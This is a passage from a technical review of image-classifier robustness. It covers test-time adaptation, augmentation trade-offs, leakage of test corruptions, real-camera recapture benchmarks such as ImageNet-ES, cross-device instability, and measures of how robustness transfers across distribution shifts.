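A batch that mixes clean and noisy pictures causes a different problem, which blending doesn't solve. Suppose a value has a mean of 0 on clean pictures and 2 on noisy ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. After normalisation, and before γ and β act, the clean pictures average −0.71 and the noisy ones 0.71, although the network was trained with an average of 0 at this point. The network would have handled the clean pictures better without the adaptation.

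The same thing can happen when the subject matter of a batch is uneven. If a wildlife camera sends a batch of only deer, the re-estimated mean includes features common to deer, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence that they are deer. ImageNet-C hides these problems because its pictures are sorted by corruption and severity, and testers can easily shuffle the categories.

Other methods go on to adjust some of the learned numbers. Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes γ and β to make the network more confident. It minimises the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

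$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

which is low when one category has almost all the probability. Results from Vasiljevic and colleagues show why this might work. VGG-16's average entropy was 1.18 on sharp pictures and 3.80 under strong defocus blur. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures, which greatly improved accuracy, also brought the entropy under that blur down to 1.66.

A network that adapts by minimising entropy can become more confident without becoming more accurate. It can reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with complete certainty. In 2023 Niu and colleagues identified three conditions in which such methods often fail: mixed corruptions, very small batches and an uneven stream of categories. They found that networks that normalise each picture separately were more stable than those with batch normalisation but could still collapse. Their method, SAR, ignores some of the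 pictures that would cause unusually large updates and looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the entropy.

Adapting over a long period brings a further risk, since each update starts from the result of the last one. Press and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a stream of gradually changing corruptions. All but one of the leading methods they tried eventually did worse than a network that didn't adapt. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

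In 2024 Niu and colleagues described forward-only adaptation, a method that suits small devices. It adjusts a few extra inputs to a transformer by trial and error, and also corrects the transformer's internal values. It doesn't calculate gradients, so it needs much less memory than Tent and can run on a compressed network whose weights are fixed. It still learns from a stream of pictures, so a developer should test it on short and mixed streams before relying on it.

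### What each method costs

Noise training adds the least computation, because generating random numbers takes almost no time. AugMix with its consistency term puts three versions of each image through the network, so each training step needs about three times the computation. DeepAugment needs a separate run over the whole training set and enough storage for the altered copies. None of these methods slows down the trained classifier.

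OpticsAugment adds about 250 milliseconds of training time per batch of 128 images. This comes to about six hours over 90 epochs on ImageNet-100, where the networks take one to two days to train on a single GPU. At the same speed, training on the full ImageNet would take about 63 extra hours.

The loss of clean accuracy matters less when the camera often produces bad pictures. On the full ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with OpticsAugment was 1.9 points less accurate on clean pictures than one with standard training, but 4.9 points more accurate on pictures blurred at severity 1. OpticsAugment therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 28% of the pictures have that much blur. At severity 3, where the gain is 12.5 points, the share needed is about 13%. In the same comparison, AugMix also improved clean accuracy, so it involved no such trade-off.

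Test-time adaptation moves the extra work from training to use. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics takes little computation, but the system has to collect a batch first, and many transformers have no stored statistics to replace. Tent also calculates gradients, which takes more time and memory. With either method, the label for a photograph can depend on the photographs that arrived with it or before it. This is a serious drawback if someone later has to reproduce a decision, for example in medical imaging or a dispute over a damaged parcel.

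AugMix or DeepAugment is a sensible starting point for a new classifier, with the camera's measured blur, noise and compression added to some of the training pictures. Adaptation is worth considering for a fixed camera whose conditions change slowly, provided the system can restore its original weights. It is a poor choice for an app that receives single photographs from thousands of different phones.

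### Detecting leaked test corruptions

Training on the camera's own faults is good engineering, but it can break ImageNet-C's rule against training on the test corruptions.

The developer should begin by listing every change made to the training pictures, including those made by others. Most of the ready-made networks that Müller and colleagues tested in 2025 had been trained with standard augmentation methods, among them AutoAugment, whose brightness and contrast changes Fischer and Alemi had overlooked. Downloaded weights can therefore already contain a leak. A restoration program placed in front of the classifier can also introduce one if it learned to remove the kind of noise that the test adds.

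A gain that peaks at the training severity is weak evidence that training at that severity caused the peak. The ResNeXt-50 trained with OpticsAugment at severity 3 gained most on OpticsBench at that severity, by 29.6 points. But the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which doesn't use these kernels, also gained most at severity 3, by 10.3 points. Gains often peak at middle severities because mild corruptions reduce accuracy only slightly, while severe ones leave little in the image to recognise.

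A better check is to compare the gain on the suspect corruption with the gain on another corruption of the same strength but a different form. The disk blur serves this purpose for OpticsAugment. At severity 3, the ResNeXt-50 gained 28 to 33 points on the four optical blurs and 24 on the disk blur. The difference roughly estimates how much the network benefited from training on those particular kernels. For noise, the comparison could be blotchy noise with the same standard deviation. For JPEG, it could be another format, compressed enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy as much as JPEG does.

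A developer can also compare altered training pictures with corrupted test pictures directly. Mintun and colleagues proposed in 2021 to run both through a network and measure the distance, in the network's internal features, from each corruption to the nearest training alteration. They found that augmentation tends to help most with corruptions that resemble it, so a very small distance suggests that the test may be less new to the network than it seems.

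Test-time adaptation can leak test labels in a less visible way. A developer who tries twenty learning rates on ImageNet-C and reports the best one has used the test labels to choose it, even though the adaptation itself needs no labels. The four spare corruptions are meant for such choices. The developer should also fix the batch size and the order of the images before the final run, since both can change the result as much as the method does.

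## Checking simulated results with a real camera

Every simulated test depends on guesses about the size of a pixel, the amount of light or the settings of a proprietary ISP. If a guess is wrong, a network can pass the test and still fail in the product. The direct check is to photograph labelled objects with the actual camera, but finding a thousand objects and photographing each one in several kinds of light is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore usually photograph labelled test images, either printed or shown on a screen, under controlled light and camera settings. They then crop each photograph to the image and give the crop to the classifier.

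Photographing the test images from a screen or print, called recapture, uses a real lens, real sensor noise and a real image signal processor (ISP). It also adds the faults of the screen or print, which can be larger than the camera effects under test.

### ImageNet-ES

In 2024 Baek and colleagues released ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 captures of 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 categories. They displayed the photographs on a large OLED television in a darkened booth and captured them with a Canon camera, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. For each photograph and lighting state, the camera took five shots on auto exposure and then one at each setting in a manual grid, which had 64 settings for the 1,000 validation images and 27 for the 1,000 test images. The test grid combined ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000 with shutter speeds of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second and apertures of f/5,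 f/9 and f/16.

The control program paused for one second after each change of setting, seven after each change of lighting and ten after each new image, and it logged every shot. Three people then looked through all the captures of each image to check that they matched the original.

Picture brightness varies by a factor of about 160,000 across the test grid. Some captures are almost black or almost white, so an average over the grid doesn't estimate what a camera user would get. The grid also omits two common faults. A slow shutter causes no motion blur because nothing moves, and a wide aperture leaves nothing out of focus because the screen is flat.

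The "best setting" below is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the labels.

| Network | Original images | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
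| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B0 are within half a point of each other on the original images but ten points apart on auto exposure. EfficientNet-B3 overtakes SwinV2-B, which has seven times as many parameters. The very large networks lose the least accuracy.

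Surprisingly, most of the networks did worse with auto exposure than their average over a grid that includes nearly black and nearly white pictures. Baek and colleagues conclude that auto exposure produces pictures that suit human taste but not neural networks. The bright screen in a dark booth may instead have caused the camera's light meter to give a wrong reading. In that case, the low figures would result from the booth and wouldn't apply to auto exposure in general.

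With the camera on auto exposure, switching off the lamps lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 4.4 points. The camera was photographing a screen, which produces its own light, so this setup is a poor test of the effect of room lighting.

### Training on captured pictures

Baek and colleagues also tested whether captured pictures are useful for training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 original validation images, then repeated this with half the training pictures replaced by random captures, leaving out any too distorted to recognise. The table gives accuracy without and with the captures.

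| Other changes to the training pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% → 51.8% | 49.6% → 55.8% |
| The same plus simple colour changes | 51.7% → 51.4% | 50.4% → 54.5% |
| The same plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4% → 57.9% | 49.1% → 53.7% |

Training on the captures reportedly improved robustness on ImageNet-C as well. The evidence is weak, because accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points in two comparisons and fell by 0.3 in the third. These tests used versions of only 1,000 photographs. The gains of four to six points on ImageNet-ES are more convincing. However, the training and test captures came from the same television, camera and lamps, so the network may partly have learned the peculiarities of the booth. Testing it on captures from a second camera and screen would show how much of the gain remains.

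Adding DeepAugment and AugMix without captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The methods may still help with real cameras, since the earlier table shows that a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with both is 21 points more accurate on auto exposure than the standard one. That network used the two methods throughout a full training run, whereas the one tested here was only briefly fine-tuned on 1,000 pictures. Baek and colleagues also list the ready-made network as pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which may also have helped.

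### Letting the network choose the exposure

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with prints, which are visible only by reflected light. They printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic banners and photographed them under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photos.

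They used both sets to test Lens, a method for choosing the exposure. Lens photographs a scene at several settings, runs every photograph through the classifier and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p\in P}\;\max_{c}\;\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_p)\big)_c$$

Here *P* is the list of camera settings, *x*ₚ is the photograph taken at setting *p*, and *c* runs over the categories. Lens needs no labels and doesn't change the network. The results below are averages over twelve networks.

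| Exposure | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting, chosen in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and network, chosen in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The last row overstates what a better controller could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if the network got any of its 27 captures right. Guessing at random among the 200 categories, independently for each capture, would score about 13% by this measure.

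Lens also did much better than test-time adaptation. On the auto-exposure captures of ImageNet-ES, three adaptation methods, including Tent, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. Lens reached 73.8% with the same network.

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which the scene has to stay still. Limiting Lens to the 18 quickest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds and left ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen images almost unchanged, but accuracy on the printed images fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. This is probably because prints only reflect light, so they come out too dark at short exposures.

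Lens also depends on the network's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated network may be most confident about a photograph it misclassifies.

### Repeating the test with other prints and another camera

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, checked whether Lens would keep its advantage in a different set-up. They printed 20 randomly chosen images from the 1,000 source images and photographed them with a Sony camera under five strengths of studio light. They used the same 27 manual settings as before and two print sizes, each with and without zoom. The table gives averages over twelve networks. The last column gives the accuracy when the best setting is chosen in hindsight for each picture and network.

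| Captures of the 20 images | Auto exposure | Lens | Best for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse data | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

On the released data, Lens beat auto exposure by 49.03% to 28.43%. In all four new set-ups it trailed by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

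With only 20 images, a difference of a point or so could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that auto exposure is better than Lens. But the images were the same in both cases, so the 20-point advantage depends on how the researchers captured the pictures. The effect of Lens also varied between networks, which the averages don't show. With the large prints, Lens raised the accuracy of the three ResNets and EfficientNet-B0 by 2 to 9 points but lowered that of most of the others.

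Print size affected accuracy far more than the choice between Lens and auto exposure did. A 500-pixel image printed at 600 dots per inch is only 21 millimetres wide. Enlarging the prints to about 13 centimetres raised accuracy with auto exposure by 32 points. A tester who had only the small prints might blame the camera for the lower accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues couldn't determine why auto exposure did so badly in the original data. The Seoul group had used a different camera, different lamps and autofocus, and hadn't published its full printing procedure. One suggested explanation is that the printed image fills only about 0.2% of the original frame, so the camera's light meter may have set the exposure for the white banner and left the image too dark. But in the first new set-up, the image was also on a white page and filled only about 0.3% of the frame, and auto exposure did much better.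 The white background alone therefore doesn't explain the poor result, unless the two cameras measure light differently.

Choosing the best exposure for each picture in hindsight still added 8 to 25 points to the auto-exposure results. Some of that gain is luck, as with the earlier figures, but a better method could improve on auto exposure. The best single setting for all pictures was within about a point of auto exposure, so any real gain would have to come from adjusting the exposure to each scene.

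A pilot study with real objects found a difference in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog in three kinds of light. Networks averaged 62.5% correct with auto exposure and 51.4% with Lens. With only twelve combinations of object and light, one extra correct answer changes a network's score by 8.3 points.

The pilot's 97.9% score for the best exposure means very little. The pilot used 288 manual settings for each combination of object and light, and counted any of 118 dog categories as correct for the dog. If the best exposure was chosen from all 288, a program guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would score about 88%.

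### Combining several exposures

Members of the Seoul group have also tried using several exposures at once. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied their method, MVP, to CLIP. MVP photographs a scene at up to 27 settings and keeps the five photographs whose early features in the network are closest in mean and variance to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, and chooses the label by a vote among them.

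| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 52.6% | 39.5% |
| Lens | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| Vote over five random exposures | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| Vote over all 27 exposures | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

MVP's method of selecting exposures improves on a vote over all 27 by less than a percentage point, but it has the practical advantage of also working with fewer photographs. With six settings to choose from, it reached 86.7% on ImageNet-ES and 63.8% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Im and colleagues suggest it for still scenes where precision matters, such as industrial inspection.

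They also found that many of Lens's wrong answers came from photographs whose features were far from those of ordinary pictures, which supports the concern about misplaced confidence. However, MVP's large lead over auto exposure comes from the same two data sets as Lens's lead. Yuan and colleagues tested only Lens, so it isn't clear whether MVP would keep its lead with other prints and cameras.

### Photographs that were blurred to begin with

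Instead of using screens or prints, testers can collect photographs that already have the fault. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, found by searching Flickr for the category names together with the word "blurry".

Every type of change that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. Larger networks, more pretraining data, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture) and varied augmentation all helped. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix made the fewest errors. This is good evidence that progress on simulated blur carries over to real blur.

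Testing a classifier on real blurry photographs doesn't show that the simulation predicts the size of the accuracy loss. The photographs have no sharp versions, so a tester can't separate the effect of blur from that of an unusual subject or angle. They also mix missed focus, camera shake and deliberate effects, and can't be used to check results for noise or compression.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the effect of changing cameras, using Google Street View pictures of shop fronts. They trained networks on pictures from a newer camera system and tested them on pictures from an older one, keeping the region and year the same. A ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, and four augmentation methods barely changed the size of the rise. Two professionally maintained cameras may be too similar for this to be a hard test.

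### One picture, five phones

Ordinary phones differ more. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a cheaper LG model, in front of a screen in a dark room. They used the phones to photograph 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from several angles, then ran the photographs through one unchanged network, MobileNetV2.

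Accuracy was similar on all five phones, at 59 to 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. It tends to grow with the number of phones, since each added phone is another chance for the results to differ, so instability figures are comparable only between tests that use the same number of devices.

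The network can label two photographs from the same phone differently. A Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without being touched in between, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Labels differed less often within one phone than between phones. For most pictures whose labels differed, the network had low confidence in both labels, so a small change in the image was enough to change the label.

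To look for causes, the researchers processed RAW files from the iPhone and the Samsung in different ways:

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| RAW conversion (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |

In the last comparison, the network classified about 9.5% of the pictures correctly only in the ImageMagick version and about 4.7% only in the Photoshop version. Most of these changes cancel out in the accuracy figures. The researchers used the two programs in place of the phones' own ISPs, which they couldn't access, so the 14.1% doesn't describe any particular phone. Running the same files on different phones showed no significant effect of the processor or operating system.

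Fine-tuning the network to make consistent predictions across such variations reduced instability by up to about 75%. These phones and this network are old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones. The difference between accuracy and agreement between phones still matters to anyone who ships one classifier to many phones, especially since embeddings can contain traces of the camera.

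### A capture procedure

Someone who wants to check a simulation against a particular camera can proceed as follows:

1. Mount the camera on a tripod. Fix the distance, zoom, focus, lamp positions and position of the target, and use the same crop for every capture of an image.
2. Photograph each image once under favourable conditions, with ample light, low ISO and accurate focus. This is the baseline capture.
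3. Change one factor at a time, such as the light level or ISO, and take at least three shots at each setting. Shuffle the order of the settings so that a lamp that dims as it warms up doesn't affect one setting more than another.
4. Leave on any automatic function that users will have on, including auto exposure, and note what it chose.
5. Run the simulation on the same source images, using the camera's measured blur and noise model. Compare the loss of accuracy, the ranking of the networks and the individual pictures they get wrong.

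The baseline separates the loss caused by recapture from the loss caused by the factor under test. On ImageNet-ES, ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original images, 80.1% on images recaptured at the best setting and 32.2% on images recaptured with auto exposure. The screen, lens and recapture process could account for the first 6 points lost, while exposure caused the other 48.

The record should include the camera's model and software version, lens, focal length, distance, ISO, shutter speed, aperture, white balance, metering mode and file format. It should also include the light level measured at the target and the size and resolution of the print, or the model and brightness of the screen. The tester should keep the uncropped files, in RAW as well as finished form where possible. Yuan and colleagues couldn't test their explanation about the light meter because they didn't have the uncropped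 originals.

The number of different scenes matters more than the number of photographs. If two cameras give results of different correctness on a share *d* of *n* scenes, and their accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With *d* = 15%, detecting a 5-point difference at two standard errors takes about 240 scenes, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 1,500. With 20 scenes, the standard error is nearly 9 points.

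Several checks help distinguish screen or print faults from camera effects. If the tester turns the print by 90 degrees, printing streaks and ink dots turn with it, while uneven blur from the lens stays in the same part of the frame. Wavy moiré patterns, which arise when the screen's pixel grid and the sensor's grid nearly line up, change when the camera moves slightly closer or further away. Dark bands that appear only at fast shutter speeds usually come from a flickering screen or lamp. The tester can also try a larger print. If the accuracy loss mostly disappears, it came from how the picture was reproduced or from its small size in the frame.

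The tester should then photograph some real objects with the same camera and light. Real objects have features that flat prints lack, such as depth, shadows and shiny surfaces, and moving some of the objects during the exposure adds motion blur. If the loss on real objects differs clearly from the loss on prints, the tester should rely on the result from the real objects and photograph more of them.

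## Whether robustness carries over to other shifts

Whether training a classifier to cope with one kind of blur also helps it with noise is a separate question from whether it helps with objects seen from odd angles. Noise is another corruption, one left out of the training. An odd angle is a natural shift, which comes from how people collect the pictures rather than from a program that alters them. Newly collected photographs and drawings are also natural shifts.

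### When training resembles the test

Gains on corruptions outside the training program are often uneven, as OpticsAugment's were. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one simple image change, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. Those trained with geometric changes still did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes didn't improve. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and slightly shifted copies look like motion blur when overlaid. Excluding the test corruptions from training, as ImageNet-C's rule requires, therefore doesn't ensure that the test is new to the network.

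To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network with ordinary training and recorded how an image change *t* alters the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of pictures:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

They then drew a large sample *A* of random alterations from a training program and found the one whose effect is closest to the average effect of a corruption *c*. They call the result the minimal sample distance:

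$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They use the distance to the nearest alteration because a network needs only a few similar training examples to handle a corruption. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images had fallen almost to zero. An average distance would not reflect this, because it grows steadily as the share falls.

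Mintun and colleagues tried 512 training programs, one for every combination of nine simple changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, but the distance measure worked poorly for brightness. Some similarities are hard to guess. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square area of each training picture, comes close to frosted-glass blur, probably because that corruption shuffles neighbouring pixels.

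### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of a method's success, the method should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance, including sparkles, concentric waves and a checkerboard of blanked squares. They set the severities so that the two benchmarks would be about equally hard for a network with ordinary training, and fixed the selection method before seeing how the augmentation methods performed.

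The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 networks and the gains over standard training calculated from them. ANT trains a network on noise that a second program has learned to make as harmful as possible.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
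| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score about the same on ImageNet-C but differ by more than four points on the new corruptions. About an eighth of Patch Gaussian's gain carries over, compared with more than half for AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter images in more varied ways. The comparison is slightly uneven because the last three rows are pretrained networks with their own training settings.

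The new set doesn't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra data, and found no consistent rise in error. A small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

An average over ten corruptions still depends heavily on which ten are chosen. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on "inverse sparkles" by only 2.4. Every method did well on blue-noise sample, a corruption that resembles impulse noise even though the distance measure places the two far apart. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be at fault. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as standard training's 57.4%. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix would still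 have an error 7.6 points lower than standard training.

### The overlapping score

The distance measure compares a training program with a corruption. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, instead compare two corruptions by training on each and testing on the other. They train three copies of a network, one on clean pictures only and the other two with corruption 1 or corruption 2 added to half the pictures. A copy's robustness *R* to a corruption is its accuracy under that corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

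$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

The subscript is the corruption used in the test, and the number in brackets is the corruption used in training, with 0 for none. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one.

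Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 90%, and training on noise raises it to 60%. Noise training therefore gains 10 points where blur training gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. Under noise, the ordinary network keeps 40%, the noise-trained one 80% and the blur-trained one 60%, so blur training gains 20 points where noise training gains 40, a ratio of 0.5. The overlapping score is the average of the two ratios, about 0.38.

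Averaging the two directions loses information that an engineer may need. A score of 0.5 can mean that each kind of training brings half the benefit of the other, or that one brings all the benefit and the other brings none. Only the first fraction is relevant to someone who plans to train on noise and expects blur.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the scores for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on ImageNet-100, using two network designs that gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly. Blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped substantially. This is encouraging for cameras, since many camera faults belong to this group. Taori, Dave and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar experiment in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). With some exceptions, their ResNet-50s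 trained on a single corruption were robust only to that corruption.

Laugros and colleagues also tested ready-made networks on two groups of ImageNet-C corruptions and on two new corruptions that do not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers a strip 10 to 45 pixels wide around the picture with one shade, and "obstruction" covers a square 50 to 120 pixels wide in the same way. The table gives corruption errors, so lower is better.

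| ResNet-50 training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four methods made the network less robust to borders and obstructions. This could affect a test of barrel distortion that fills the empty edges with black, because the black border, rather than the distortion, might reduce a network's accuracy.

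All four methods helped more with noise, blur and pixelation than with the other corruptions. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C, where these related corruptions make up eight of the fifteen, so methods that deal with them score better. That can't be the whole explanation, since stylised training shows the same pattern and, unlike the other three methods, wasn't designed to resist common corruptions.

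### Blur that depends on distance

ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally, but a badly focused camera leaves objects at some distances sharp. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) simulate this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* by splitting a scene into layers by depth, blurring each layer according to its distance from the plane of focus, and recombining them. ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so a second network estimates the depth.

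Networks that do well on the uniform corruptions in ImageNet-C generally also do well on the more realistic ones in ImageNet-3DCC, so robustness carries over to some extent. But ANT, which beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, only matches it on ImageNet-3DCC, and adding AugMix to DeepAugment helps much less there than on ImageNet-C. ANT also does worse than AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar. The results on these two independently built tests suggest that part of ANT's lead is specific to ImageNet-C.

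Kar and colleagues also report low average correlations between corruptions (0.28 to 0.32). Those figures come from a network that estimates surface orientation, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence that robustness rarely transfers in classifiers.

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on naturally shifted photographs, so a high score on a shifted test set may reflect only a network's general quality. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network's score on the shifted set with the score its clean accuracy would predict.

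They start with networks that have had no special training for robustness, and plot each one's accuracy on the shifted pictures against its clean accuracy. The points lie close to a line after a logit transformation of both accuracies, so the predicted accuracy β for a clean accuracy *x* is given by

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

where *a* and *b* come from the fit. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

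$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

If the line predicts 60% on the shifted pictures and a network scores 63%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

Positive effective robustness doesn't prove that the training method was worth using. Suppose the same network had higher clean accuracy before the training and scored 64% on the shifted pictures, exactly as the line predicted. The training has raised its effective robustness from 0 to 3 points but lowered its accuracy on the shifted pictures by one point. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the shifted pictures relative robustness, and say that a useful method should improve both measures.

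### Corruptions compared with natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings. These included 38 image corruptions and seven natural shifts, four of which compare ordinary ImageNet pictures with pictures from another source. For these four, the table shows how well the line fits (an *r*² of 1 is a perfect fit) and how strongly robustness to corruptions correlates with effective robustness on the new pictures.

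| Test set | Pictures | *r*² of the line | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied positions, viewpoints and backgrounds | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues found no high correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to the other shifts they tested. There was practically no correlation for ObjectNet, and they found none for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They conclude that an average over many corruptions doesn't measure robustness in general.

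Both of the higher correlations are for video frames, which often contain compression artefacts and motion blur. That may be why corruption robustness matters more there, though the study didn't test this. Some of its other results fit this explanation. On YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained with JPEG compression scored 6.3 points more than a plain one, and one trained with Gaussian noise scored 4.0 points more. These gains didn't appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

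Even if robustness to a corruption correlates well with results on new pictures, training on that corruption may not help with them. Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur predicted results on new pictures better than robustness to most other corruptions did, but networks trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the new pictures.

Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the benefit was small and unreliable. On ImageNetV2, the best network lost 7.5 points of accuracy, when the predicted loss was 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

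### Where augmentation helped on real pictures

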